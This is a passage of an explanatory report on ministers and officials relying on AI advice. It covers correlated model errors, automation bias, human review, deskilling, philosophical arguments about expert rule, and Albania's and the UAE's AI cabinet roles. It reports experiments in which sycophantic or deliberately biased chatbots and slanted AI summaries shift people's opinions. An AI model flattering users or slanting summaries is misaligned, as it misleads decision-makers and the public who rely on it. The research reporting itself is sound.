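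Shared sources are more dangerous when all the advisers agree. If all three had independently predicted success, the odds of success would be 84 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If the two humans had only repeated the answer from the minister's own system, the odds would still be 9 to 1. A minister who mistook this for independent agreement would put the risk of failure at about 1% when it was 10%.

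### Many ministries and a few models

If 20 ministries put the same question to 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, on average two ministries will get a wrong answer, and the other 18 may notice. If all 20 instead get the same answer from one model that is also right 90% of the time, the average number of wrong ministries is still two, but there is a 10% chance that all 20 are wrong, and no ministry will have a different answer that might expose the error.

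Real ministries ask different questions, and a model's answers vary with the wording, so the ministries' errors would not match this closely. But a model could repeatedly overestimate how many people claim a benefit they are entitled to. That error could affect the welfare ministry's forecast, the finance ministry's costing and the auditor's review of both, and governments normally rely on these bodies to catch one another's mistakes. British departments already choose largely among Microsoft, Google and OpenAI products. Buying from different suppliers may only partly solve the problem, since Claude and Gemini tended to fail on the same psychology experiments in the CogGym tests.

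Human advisers already share influences such as their training, and AI adds one that is harder to see. A minister may know that two advisers trained at the same university, but not that they asked the same chatbot for advice. Departments could require advisers to write down a provisional judgment before they consult AI, and to name the system they used.

For a decision as large as a pension reform, a government should also pay one team to work without the shared model. That team may be less accurate than the model, but its judgment is still useful if its errors are independent of the model's. An independent adviser who is right 70% of the time changes the odds that an answer is right by a factor of 2.33, while a hundred more copies of the model's answer leave those odds unchanged.

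### Whether a true belief is enough for a minister

The arguments for preemption are about how to reach true or accurate beliefs, but a minister also has to explain her decisions to parliament and the public. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who has the day off when a colleague reviews her patient's tests. The colleague later has time to tell her only the diagnosis, pancreatic cancer, which Matilda passes on to the patient. Her belief is true and comes from a reliable source, but she cannot answer questions about the tests. Lackey argues that an expert should not make such a statement unless she can respond to questions and challenges.

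Suppose a minister announces a rent cap because an accurate AI system predicts that it will work. Her office requires her to answer questions about the cap, though nobody expects her to be a housing expert. Opponents will want to know why she expects it to work in this city, who will lose from it and what she will do if construction falls. She cannot answer any of these questions by citing the system's track record.

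A well-supported belief is enough for some parts of an official's case for a policy. A finance minister can quote an official growth forecast without understanding the model behind it, because the forecasters can explain it to anyone who asks. She could cite an AI forecast in the same way if the system's record were public and someone could answer for its methods. But a well-supported forecast is not enough to defend the whole decision, which also depends on value judgments that no forecast can settle.

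In Grundmann's account, a layperson first accepts the expert's judgment and then works to understand the reasons for it, until she can perhaps reach the same conclusion herself. This order suits a student, who has years to learn the reasons, but a minister with several other decisions to make that day will often accept the judgment without going on to understand it.

Jäger thinks that good authorities should help people understand a subject from the start. Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts connect, including how strongly each reason supports or undermines a claim. He describes "Socratic" authorities, who may not know the answer but can introduce people to new reasons and help them see how their own reasons fit in. Good teachers do this when they show pupils where they went wrong instead of just giving them the right answer. Similarly, an AI system could prompt a minister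 to explain why she favours a rent cap, show her which studies bear on each reason, and point out that her argument assumes landlords will not sell. This could help her even if the system predicted the cap's effects no better than her specialist did.

Lackey thinks that people should treat experts as advisers and weigh what they say, as jurors weigh expert testimony. Lackey also thinks that people who cannot tell which adviser is more reliable can still recognise a good one by noticing who explains the issues clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. This test is reasonable for a hospital's ethics consultant, Lackey's example, but poor for a chatbot, whose fluency is no sign of accuracy. A chatbot's explanation may also omit whatever made its forecast accurate, so a minister who repeats the explanation in public may be giving bad reasons for a good forecast.

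A minister's officials can find out whether she understands the case for a policy by questioning her for ten minutes, without the chatbot, before she announces it. They could ask what the policy depends on, who will be worse off and what evidence would change her mind. If she cannot answer, she needs another briefing, however accurate the forecast is.

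## How officials respond to AI advice in practice

The arguments about deference assume that officials can control how much an AI system's advice affects them. Experiments suggest this control is limited. People sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice (over-reliance), sometimes reject its good advice (under-reliance), and sometimes follow it mainly when it fits what they already believe (selective reliance). Few of these experiments involved people who write or approve policy. Most tested members of the public or staff who decide individual cases, so the results may not apply to policymakers.

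### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny or to miss what it leaves out. An official who copies a wrong figure from an AI summary makes an error of commission. One who overlooks a policy's effect on lodgers because the summary doesn't mention them makes an error of omission. Researchers first documented both errors with older kinds of automation, in settings such as aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. Chatbots may make the bias harder to resist. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that an LLM gives advice on many subjects in one consistent voice, so users can't tell from its tone when it moves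 to a subject it handles badly.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in public-sector decisions and did not find it. In their Dutch experiments, participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In studies of 605 and 904 members of the public, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's. This comparison can't rule out that they relied too much on both.

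The larger of these studies also tested selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. A third study, of 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If they are right, this alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

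*'Just like I thought'* (2023) found a more ordinary kind of selective reliance among Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed a mock predictive-policing system when its recommendations matched their professional judgment. An official who is right 70% of the time, and follows a 90% accurate system only when it matches her judgment, will become more confident but still be right only 70% of the time. Even so, suspicion of advice that contradicts experience is often sensible.

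### What policymakers say they want

The best evidence on policymakers themselves is about their preferences. Burlacu, in *GenAI*, reports a discrete choice experiment with 813 Italian policymakers. They chose between evidence summaries that differed in cost, delivery time and who produced them: experts, AI, or AI with expert review. The researcher can then estimate from their choices how much of one feature they would give up for another.

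The policymakers strongly disliked summaries produced by AI alone, even after accounting for the savings in money and time. At equal cost and speed, they preferred AI with expert review to either AI or experts alone. Those told that the AI model had been validated specifically for evidence synthesis were significantly more willing to accept AI than those told it was general-purpose. Preferences varied with attitudes to AI, but not with gender or institutional role. Burlacu has so far published only an abstract, which gives no effect sizes.

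It is reasonable to distrust a system that nobody has tested for the task, so the dislike of AI-only summaries is not necessarily under-reliance. Consumers show a similar preference for human advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found a strong "human superiority effect".

Policymakers may receive advice in practice that they would not choose in a survey. The multi-country survey *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) found that public employees mostly use ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and that they usually start using these tools individually, without their institution adopting them. A policymaker who would refuse to buy an AI-only summary may therefore read one without knowing it.

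### How much weight people give to AI advice

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured how much weight people gave different advisers in a forecasting game. Their 69 participants played city managers for a university course assignment. In each round they read about a municipal task, such as predicting how many applications a grant scheme would receive. They made a forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. The researchers had set all the numbers in advance, but attributed the advice to the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

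A weight of 0 means that a player ignored the advice, and 1 means that the player adopted it completely. Liu and Sinchaisri calculated the weights in two ways:

| Adviser named on the screen | One weight fitted to all rounds | Average of players' own weights |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The city's AI system ranks first by one method and last by the other because the fitted weight depends more on rounds in which the advice was far from the player's first forecast. The margins of error are also wide (0.42 to 0.79 for the fitted weight on the city's system), and everyone did the tasks in the same order. The game therefore provides no good evidence that people favour either AI or human advice. It does show that players used advice without simply adopting it, and in the first part of the game their average error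 fell from 69.4 to 45.6 after they saw it.

In rounds where both AI systems gave advice, the players' final forecasts fitted this formula:

final forecast = 0.35 × first forecast + 0.37 × city's AI + 0.28 × personal AI

Liu and Sinchaisri use such weights to study a problem that ministers' advisers now face. If advisers can predict what a minister's chatbot will tell her, they can cancel its influence by shifting their own figure the other way. Suppose a department correctly expects 500 applications and the chatbot predicts 600. If the minister averages the two figures she is given, the department can bring her to 500 by reporting 400. But if her own first guess was 400 and she uses the weights from the game, she ends up at 456, when the honest figure would have brought her to 493. If she doesn't consult the chatbot, the department's 400 matches her own guess and gives her no reason to change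 it.

In the game, shifted advice led to an average error of 24.9, compared with 30.3 for unshifted advice. Chance could explain the difference, and the researchers had calculated the shift from the correct answer, which no real adviser has. In their model, the adviser can steer the minister to the exact decision he wants if she always consults the chatbot or never does, but not if she consults it unpredictably. A minister can remove some of the temptation to shift figures by telling her officials what the chatbot said, so that they can explain why they disagree with it.

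### Flattery, labels and slanted summaries

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether a sycophantic chatbot pushes people further towards the choices they already favour. The 1,510 participants, all American adults, each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help or after talking for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

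The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no conversation did. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but did not significantly widen it compared with no conversation. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would drive choices apart.

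The likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions facts and objections that the user had not considered. This is reassuring about everyday use, but a minister who has already defended a policy in public may be harder to persuade than a participant in an experiment deciding how much to invest. Agreement also isn't always an improvement, because people may converge by all adopting the chatbot's view, which would increase the risk that many ministries share one model's error. The gain in accuracy suggests that people converged partly because of the information they received. Nobody can check accuracy on questions without a correct answer, yet the ordinary chatbot made people more confident in their answers to those questions too.

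Telling readers that AI wrote a text seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 American adults a message supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but participants were told that the author was an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or were told nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Older participants, however, responded less favourably to the AI label.

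The 9.74-point rise is the change in people's views from before reading to after. No comparison group read nothing, so some of the rise may come from asking the same question twice. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people have firm opinions, which is true of many technical questions that reach a minister. A note saying "drafted with AI" is useful for the record, but a department shouldn't expect it to make the minister read more critically.

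A summary can influence opinion even if every fact in it is right. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,912 American adults. Participants read either Wikipedia or GPT-4o summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a student protest movement of 1968, then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of ordinary GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57 and readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations.

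This effect is small, and it comes from only two events and an old model. It was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Wikipedia is also not a perfectly neutral standard, so the result shows that the choice of summary matters but not which summary was fairer. When Shu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to take a liberal view, the effect doubled to 0.28 standard deviations. Instructing it to take a conservative view moved opinion 0.13 standard deviations the other way.

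Other experiments with deliberately biased tools found similar effects. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* reports that Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the bias of the chatbot they used when making political decisions. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes an experiment in which people wrote about an issue with a biased tool that suggested how to complete their sentences. Their views moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with a control group. Officials draft with AI assistants in a similar way, although these participants weren't drafting government advice.

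Summarising can change a text's tone even without deliberate bias. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive. If summaries of consultation replies were also more positive than the originals, a minister could underestimate the public's objections.

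### Whether human review catches the errors

The Italian policymakers wanted an expert to review what AI produced, and many governments require something similar. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, so almost any human involvement satisfies them. Others require that a person be free to override the algorithm. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that the reviewer can override the system, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information. None defines "meaningful" precisely enough to tell whether a particular review qualifies.

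Green argues that most of the evidence is against rules requiring human review of algorithms, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, and so detain more people. Explaining an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in the output even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and instructions to verify. Green also objects that requiring human review makes faulty systems seem safe, so governments adopt these systems instead of fixing or rejecting them.

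Green found that when people see an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk, they give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A brief with precise figures for a policy's cost and one vague sentence about its fairness might likewise make a minister care more about cost, even though a reviewer would find no errors in the brief.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment on human review by the European Commission's research centre. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a fair system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a biased system that favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. Participants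 with the biased system followed its advice as often as those with the fair system followed theirs, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals choosing between two applicants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. Choosing at random would have matched the advice about half the time. The professionals therefore weren't following the AI blindly, but their independence did not help them correct its bias. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

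Human review sometimes works. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, probably because they had other information about the families. Green's evidence comes mostly from decisions about individuals, often based on a score, whereas someone reviewing a policy brief can open the sources, ask a colleague and take a day over it. But the reviewer gets little feedback, since years may pass before anyone knows whether a forecast was right. Even quick feedback may not be enough. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

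Reviewers are best at catching errors visible on the page, such as a wrong total or a claim that contradicts something they know. They are likely to miss an omitted study, a slanted emphasis or a plausible error outside their field. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that effective reviewers need access to the relevant facts, self-control, the right intentions and the power to change the outcome. An official who has only the chatbot's own summary to check a brief against may have the power to reject it but lacks the facts needed to judge it.

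### What has helped

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research finding that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. It also cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the page of a study that supports a claim should therefore help an official more than a paragraph explaining the chatbot's confidence.

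Departments can also collect human and AI judgments separately and combine them. *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* compared public managers' and AI assessments of 2,000 real job candidates and found that combining the two may reduce ethnic bias. The study is valuable because it used real public managers, but hiring has little in common with forecasting the effects of a rent cap.

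Green would place the main responsibility on institutions instead of individual reviewers. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human review works. The public would then have to review and approve this case before the agency could use the algorithm. Governments that have already given general-purpose assistants to tens of thousands of staff did not follow this order, but they can still test their reviewers. A department could plant 20 errors in AI-written briefs, including a few missing studies, and count how many the reviewers find. If they find six, an official's sign-off gives the minister little protection. Adding the reviewer's name to the brief would help establish who was responsible, but it would not make the reviewer better at finding errors.

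### Whether officials will lose the skill to check

People learn to check evidence partly by gathering it themselves. In the British trial of evidence reviews, AI saved time mostly in analysing the papers. A junior official doing that analysis might have learned which journals publish weak studies, or how the claims in an abstract can go beyond the data. If AI does this work for every new recruit, a department may eventually have nobody who can tell when the AI is wrong.

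Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Green cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on how automating part of a task can make the rest harder and cause people's skills to deteriorate. *Trusting the Tool* describes a more recent study of work with LLMs, which found that fluent help gave people a strong sense of understanding while they learned the least. In a survey cited in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), knowledge workers reported making less mental effort when they use generative AI. Self-reports are weak evidence of lost skill, since someone can save effort on formatting without becoming worse at judging a study.

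The claim that junior officials will become unable to check AI advice is plausible but still conjecture. The damage could stay hidden for years, because senior officials who trained without AI can do the checking until they retire. But a junior who asks a chatbot to criticise her reading of a study may learn faster than one whose manager has no time to comment. Some skills, such as searching databases by hand, may also stop being worth the effort, though officials will still need to recognise when a study doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

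A large department could test whether early practice without AI helps officials spot errors. It could randomly assign half its new recruits to write their first ten evidence summaries without AI, then give everyone briefs with planted errors a year later. Until there are results, managers can ask juniors to read two or three of the main studies and write half a page on them before opening the AI's summary. This uses some of the time that AI saves, but it gives juniors practice and an independent view to compare with the AI's.

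## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Suppose a housing department has an AI system that predicts the effects of housing policies better than anyone on the staff, and officials can still catch the system's mistakes. A taxpayer might then ask why the minister should make the final decision. Plato raised the same question about human experts, comparing democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm and ignore the only person who can navigate.

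### From knowing to ruling

In *Democratic Authority*, published in 2008, the philosopher David Estlund reduces the case for rule by those who know, which he calls epistocracy, to three claims:

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others, whatever people vote for.
2. Some people know the better answers more reliably than others do.
3. Those who know better should therefore have authority over the rest.

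Estlund accepts that there are better and worse answers. A farm policy that causes a famine is bad even if every voter supported it. He also grants that some people probably know the better answers more often. The forecasting record of the best AI systems supports part of the same claim about them. But knowing the better answers also requires knowing what a government *ought* to do, and no AI system has a track record on that.

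Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that someone has authority over others because they know better. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian, for example, may know exactly what you should eat, but that gives her no right to decide what you eat.

Raz's account of authority seems more favorable to experts. An AI system appears to qualify as a practical authority over a minister if two conditions hold. She would do better by following its directives than by using her own judgment, and the matter is not one that people had better decide for themselves, even if they make some mistakes. Choosing a spouse is such a matter, and many democrats think choosing laws is another.

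Estlund supports his reply with a general requirement that nobody may rule others by force without a justification every qualified point of view could accept. Irrational or vicious views don't qualify, so a racist's objection can't block a law against discrimination. But reasonable people disagree about who is wise enough to rule, and any of them can block a proposal to put the wise in charge.

John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people. Estlund accepts that education may improve judgment, but objects that educated people may also share biases. A government could try to correct for the known ones, such as those of class, but others may be undiscovered. A citizen can reasonably raise this objection without being able to prove it.

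The same objection applies to AI. AlgorithmWatch found one hidden bias in a chatbot's advice only by running matched tests, and a citizen could reasonably suspect that others remain. However, another part of Estlund's case is weaker against AI. Extra votes for graduates are hard to accept partly because they rank some citizens above others, whereas under an AI ruler all citizens would rank equally low. But citizens would still be unequal in practice, because the people who trained the system, chose its objectives or could switch it off would have far more power than everyone else.

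Estlund doesn't fully define who counts as qualified. This matters because if supporters of AI rule could dismiss every doubter as irrational, the requirement would protect nobody. Democracy must also meet the requirement, since it forces laws on people who voted against them. Estlund thinks it does, because giving everyone an equal vote ranks nobody above anyone else and because democratic decisions tend to be better than random ones. Fairness alone would not be enough, since tossing a coin is also fair.

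### A right to competent government

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that incompetence takes away a person's right to rule, not that knowledge gives anyone that right. He compares voters and governments to jurors, who wrong a defendant if they sleep through the evidence or convict because they dislike his religion, even if he happens to be guilty. Brennan thinks that citizens have the same right as defendants to competent decisions, since voters and governments can also deprive people of their liberty, property or lives.

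This argument avoids the expert/boss fallacy, since dismissing a bad juror doesn't put anyone else in charge. It has more difficulty meeting Estlund's requirement, because someone has to write the test of competence and people can reasonably disagree about what it should include. Brennan suggests that citizens could choose the test by an ordinary vote, because people may be better at recognising competence than at exercising it.

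One of his proposals, "government by simulated oracle", would suit present-day AI. Everyone votes, takes a short test of political facts and reports details such as age and income. Statisticians then estimate what the public would have wanted if everyone had got full marks, and the government acts on the estimate. An LLM could extend the method from votes to the details of a bill. But the estimate assumes that well-informed people differ from otherwise similar people only in what they know. If people who enjoy learning about politics also have a different temperament, the estimate would mistakenly attribute the effects of that temperament to knowledge, and the government would impose them on everyone.

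Brennan's principle is more convincing when applied to ministers. A finance minister who ignores a public forecast with a far better record than her own hunches, and can't say why, resembles the sleeping juror. People who lose their jobs as a result have a fair complaint. But she can meet her duty to them and still make the decision herself, by consulting the forecast and explaining any departure from it. The principle also counts against handing decisions to AI too early. Nobody has shown that AI systems can reliably estimate what difference a rent cap would make, so a government that let one decide on the cap would violate the right that Brennan defends.

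### Who sets the aims and who finds the means

Most democracies try to use experts without being ruled by them. In a 1960s essay, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three models of how this might work.

In the **decisionist** model, which Habermas associates with Max Weber, politicians choose the aims by an act of will and experts report how to achieve them. A minister who wants lower rents asks an AI system for the cheapest method, and the exchange doesn't cover whether lower rents are the right aim. In the **technocratic** model, experts work out what circumstances require and the politician merely approves it. Habermas considers this an illusion, because technical knowledge can't settle which outcomes people should prefer. In the **pragmatic** model, which he takes from John Dewey, politicians and experts revise aims and means together.

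A chatbot suits this back-and-forth well. A minister who asks about a rent cap may learn that it could reduce housebuilding, realise she cares more about evictions than rents, and ask for a different policy. Germany's digital minister describes using Claude in much the same way. But Habermas wanted the exchange to stay connected to public debate, where the people affected can explain their needs, and a minister alone with a chatbot may revise her aims sensibly without hearing from them.

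Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, proposes a division of labour in which citizens set society's aims and experts find the means. Few people have time to learn housing economics, but they can say whether they would accept fewer new flats in return for more secure tenancies. Experts also limit what politicians may claim. If hardly any economist accepts a party's theory of inflation, the party should not be able to base a law on it. For citizens to remain in charge, experts must honestly pursue the citizens' aims. Some people, such as specialist journalists and party researchers, must also understand enough of the experts' work to notice when this isn't happening.

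AI could join the experts in this scheme, if aims and means can be separated at all. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, explain why control would be difficult. They treat AI as an agent to which a principal, such as a government or the public, delegates a task. The principal may be unable to assess the agent's work, may come to depend on the agent, or may have no way to contest its decisions. These problems get worse as the agent becomes more competent than the principal. Christiano's partly informed intermediaries therefore become more valuable as AI improves. A party that replaces its researchers with a chatbot loses people who might notice that the advice no longer serves its voters' aims.

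AI could better filter unsupported claims out of a party's manifesto by checking every factual claim against the research in an afternoon. But if every party used the same model, a theory that the model wrongly rejects might never reach voters. Human experts make this less likely because they disagree in public, so voters can see which minority theories still have serious defenders.

### Deference that citizens can withdraw

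In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont objects to what she calls blind deference, in which citizens are expected to accept decisions they have no power to influence or control. She objects even if the decisions are good, because people who govern themselves should be able to see the laws they obey as laws they could endorse, and they can't if they never learn the reasons for them. Her other objection is practical. Many policies work only if millions of people cooperate. Even a well-designed recycling scheme, for example, fails if households don't sort their waste. A government therefore can't get far ahead of what its citizens understand and accept.

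Citizens already defer on most subjects. Few have read the rules on aircraft maintenance, and it would waste time if everyone did. But this deference isn't blind if people can find out the reasons for the rules, object to them and get them changed. An elected parliament doesn't guarantee this by itself. If its members pass an AI-drafted bill that none of them can explain, their constituents have nobody to ask for the reasons.

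Alfred Moore's *Critical Elitism* (2017) explains how experts can have authority without blind deference. In his view, their authority in a democracy depends on the public always being able to challenge it. Most people never will, but their silence is evidence of acceptance as long as others with the motive and skill to object are free to do so.

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* uses Moore's ideas to argue against giving AI a privileged role in deciding what information is trustworthy. It proposes that AI instead be one intermediary among many people who check and contest one another's claims. The paper describes a circular problem in designing AI to detect misinformation. To know that the system reliably picks out false claims, its designers must already have another reliable way to tell which claims are false. Forecasts largely avoid this problem, but it remains for disputed claims about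 what a policy caused, which ministers often need advice on.

The paper also borrows Moore's idea of "deliberative acceptance". Experts who still disagree with a committee's conclusion may go along with it for practical purposes if they think they had a fair hearing. A minister who reads that dissenting economists accepted a report in this way learns what the committee concluded and that the dissenters thought they were heard fairly. A chatbot can present the dissenters' arguments fairly, but they took no part in producing its answer and haven't agreed to go along with it.

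People can still challenge AI advice if governments publish the request, the documents supplied, the model version and the answer. A tenants' union could then send the same request with another minister's name in it, or add a study that the department left out, and report any change in the answer. This would be much easier than reconstructing how a human adviser reached a view. Some requests contain confidential material, but a department could publish many others with little effort.

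### Whether a fully explained AI would meet the objection

John Danaher brought several of these concerns together in *The Threat of Algocracy*, a paper from 2016. Algocracy is a system in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit how people can take part in them. In outline, Danaher argues that:

1. Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand how they come about.
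2. Relying on algorithms reduces people's ability to do both.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The argument combines a complaint about opacity, that people can't follow the reasoning, with a complaint about exclusion, that they have no say. Either can be true without the other:

| | Citizens can change the decision | Citizens cannot change the decision |
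|---|---|---|
| **They can follow the reasoning** | Parliament debates a published AI costing of a rent cap, then votes | A published formula sets all rents, and parliament has no power to amend it |
| **They cannot follow it** | A finance minister uses an accurate forecast that nobody can explain, and parliament can reject her budget | A secret system sets all rents, with no appeal |

Fully explaining an AI would resolve the complaint about opacity but not the complaint about exclusion. With the published formula, tenants could check every step of the calculation and still have no way to change the rule. Estlund's question would still apply, because even a complete proof that the AI was right would not give it the right to decide.

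Explanation helps people take part, because it is hard to argue against a cost estimate without seeing its assumptions. But the forecast in the table seems acceptable to most people, who already tolerate experts they can't follow if someone has tested the results and elected politicians control their use. For advice, the complaint about exclusion is therefore the more serious one. Opacity matters most when it prevents anyone from finding an error or forming an objection.

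A defender of AI rule could reply that citizens don't need a say in every decision. Many parliaments give a central bank a general aim, such as stable prices, and let it set interest rates, though few voters understand its models. Parliament could likewise let an AI system set rents within limits, and repeal the law if the results were bad. This is the best argument for delegation, which might be acceptable for narrow, measurable tasks. But a parliament can question central bankers and replace them with other economists. If a housing department had dismissed the staff who used to set rents, parliament could still legally end the arrangement but might have nobody left to take over. Wuttke and colleagues call this problem dependency.

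Danaher was pessimistic about the remedies. Banning such systems would mean giving up their benefits, and human reviewers may be unable to keep up as the systems become more complex. He wrote before chatbots, which can answer a citizen's questions in plain language, though their explanations don't always match how they reached the answer.

### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella to his cabinet as minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He promised it would make tenders free of corruption. Diella began as a chatbot that the state's information agency built with Microsoft and OpenAI technology, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella.

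More than a year later, Diella does not award contracts. On 17 November 2026, Rama announced that the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system, in a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella is to assemble a file on each bidder from more than 40 public registers, so businesses no longer have to collect documents. It is also being prepared to help write technical specifications, calculate the maximum price and assess bids, but people will make the decisions. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement as autumn of next year, presumably 2027. In October, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* had announced a start "within autumn", but Rama's speech fits the later date better.

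Rama now rejects rule by machine in terms close to Estlund's. He told the United Nations in September that no machine has democratic legitimacy, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports. He said every decision that affects the public must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held to account.

Whoever writes a tender's specifications can determine which firms are able to win it. If Diella drafts the specifications, sets the maximum price and assesses the bids, as planned, the official who signs the contract may have little left to decide. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni, kryeministri Rama zbulon rolin* reports Rama's promise that losing bidders will be able to check the process by hand, page by page. Moore would want this kind of safeguard, but it will help only if the pages record how Diella reached its assessments and someone independent hears the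 complaints.

The people behind an AI system also remain important when its title suggests that it acts alone, because those who configure it can take bribes even though the system can't. As of September 2026, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

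### The adviser in the UAE cabinet

The United Arab Emirates gave AI a lesser title but placed it closer to major policy decisions. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. In September 2026 he launched an AI adviser for the cabinet, which has no vote. Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* describes it as a means to faster, more accurate and more efficient decisions, but these are the government's hopes. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know what it recommended, when ministers disagreed with it and whether the system or the ministers turned out to be right.

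Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, has taken a similar step. In September its Executive Council, which is separate from the federal cabinet, held its first meeting with an AI platform built on agents. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that AI tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes". Shaping a discussion can be more influential than casting one vote among many, especially if every member starts from the same AI-written analysis. The federal cabinet's latest project, the FedAI platform it approved in November, is for government services, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

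Theories that reserve decisions for elected people are hard to apply to the United Arab Emirates, where voters do not choose the cabinet. A limited electorate elects half the members of the Federal National Council, whose role is mainly advisory. The AI adviser has therefore not taken a decision away from voters. Estlund would ask what gives the cabinet itself the right to decide, and good advice would not answer that question. Brennan's principle offers a better defence of the adviser, because people in any country are better off if their rulers decide competently. Lafont's concern remains, since citizens with little power to influence the cabinet must defer to its decisions however good the AI's advice is.

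### How citizens react

Wuttke and colleagues tested how AI in government affects people's trust and sense of control. In their British survey experiment, 1,198 participants each read short descriptions of three public tasks: collecting taxes, approving welfare benefits and assessing risk for bail. In each description, either human officials did the work, AI did it with benefits such as greater efficiency, or AI did it with those benefits and one risk. The risk was that government would become dependent on AI, that people could not fully contest its decisions, or that its workings were hard to assess.

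Describing only the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also increased the feeling of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Adding any of the risks had a much larger effect:

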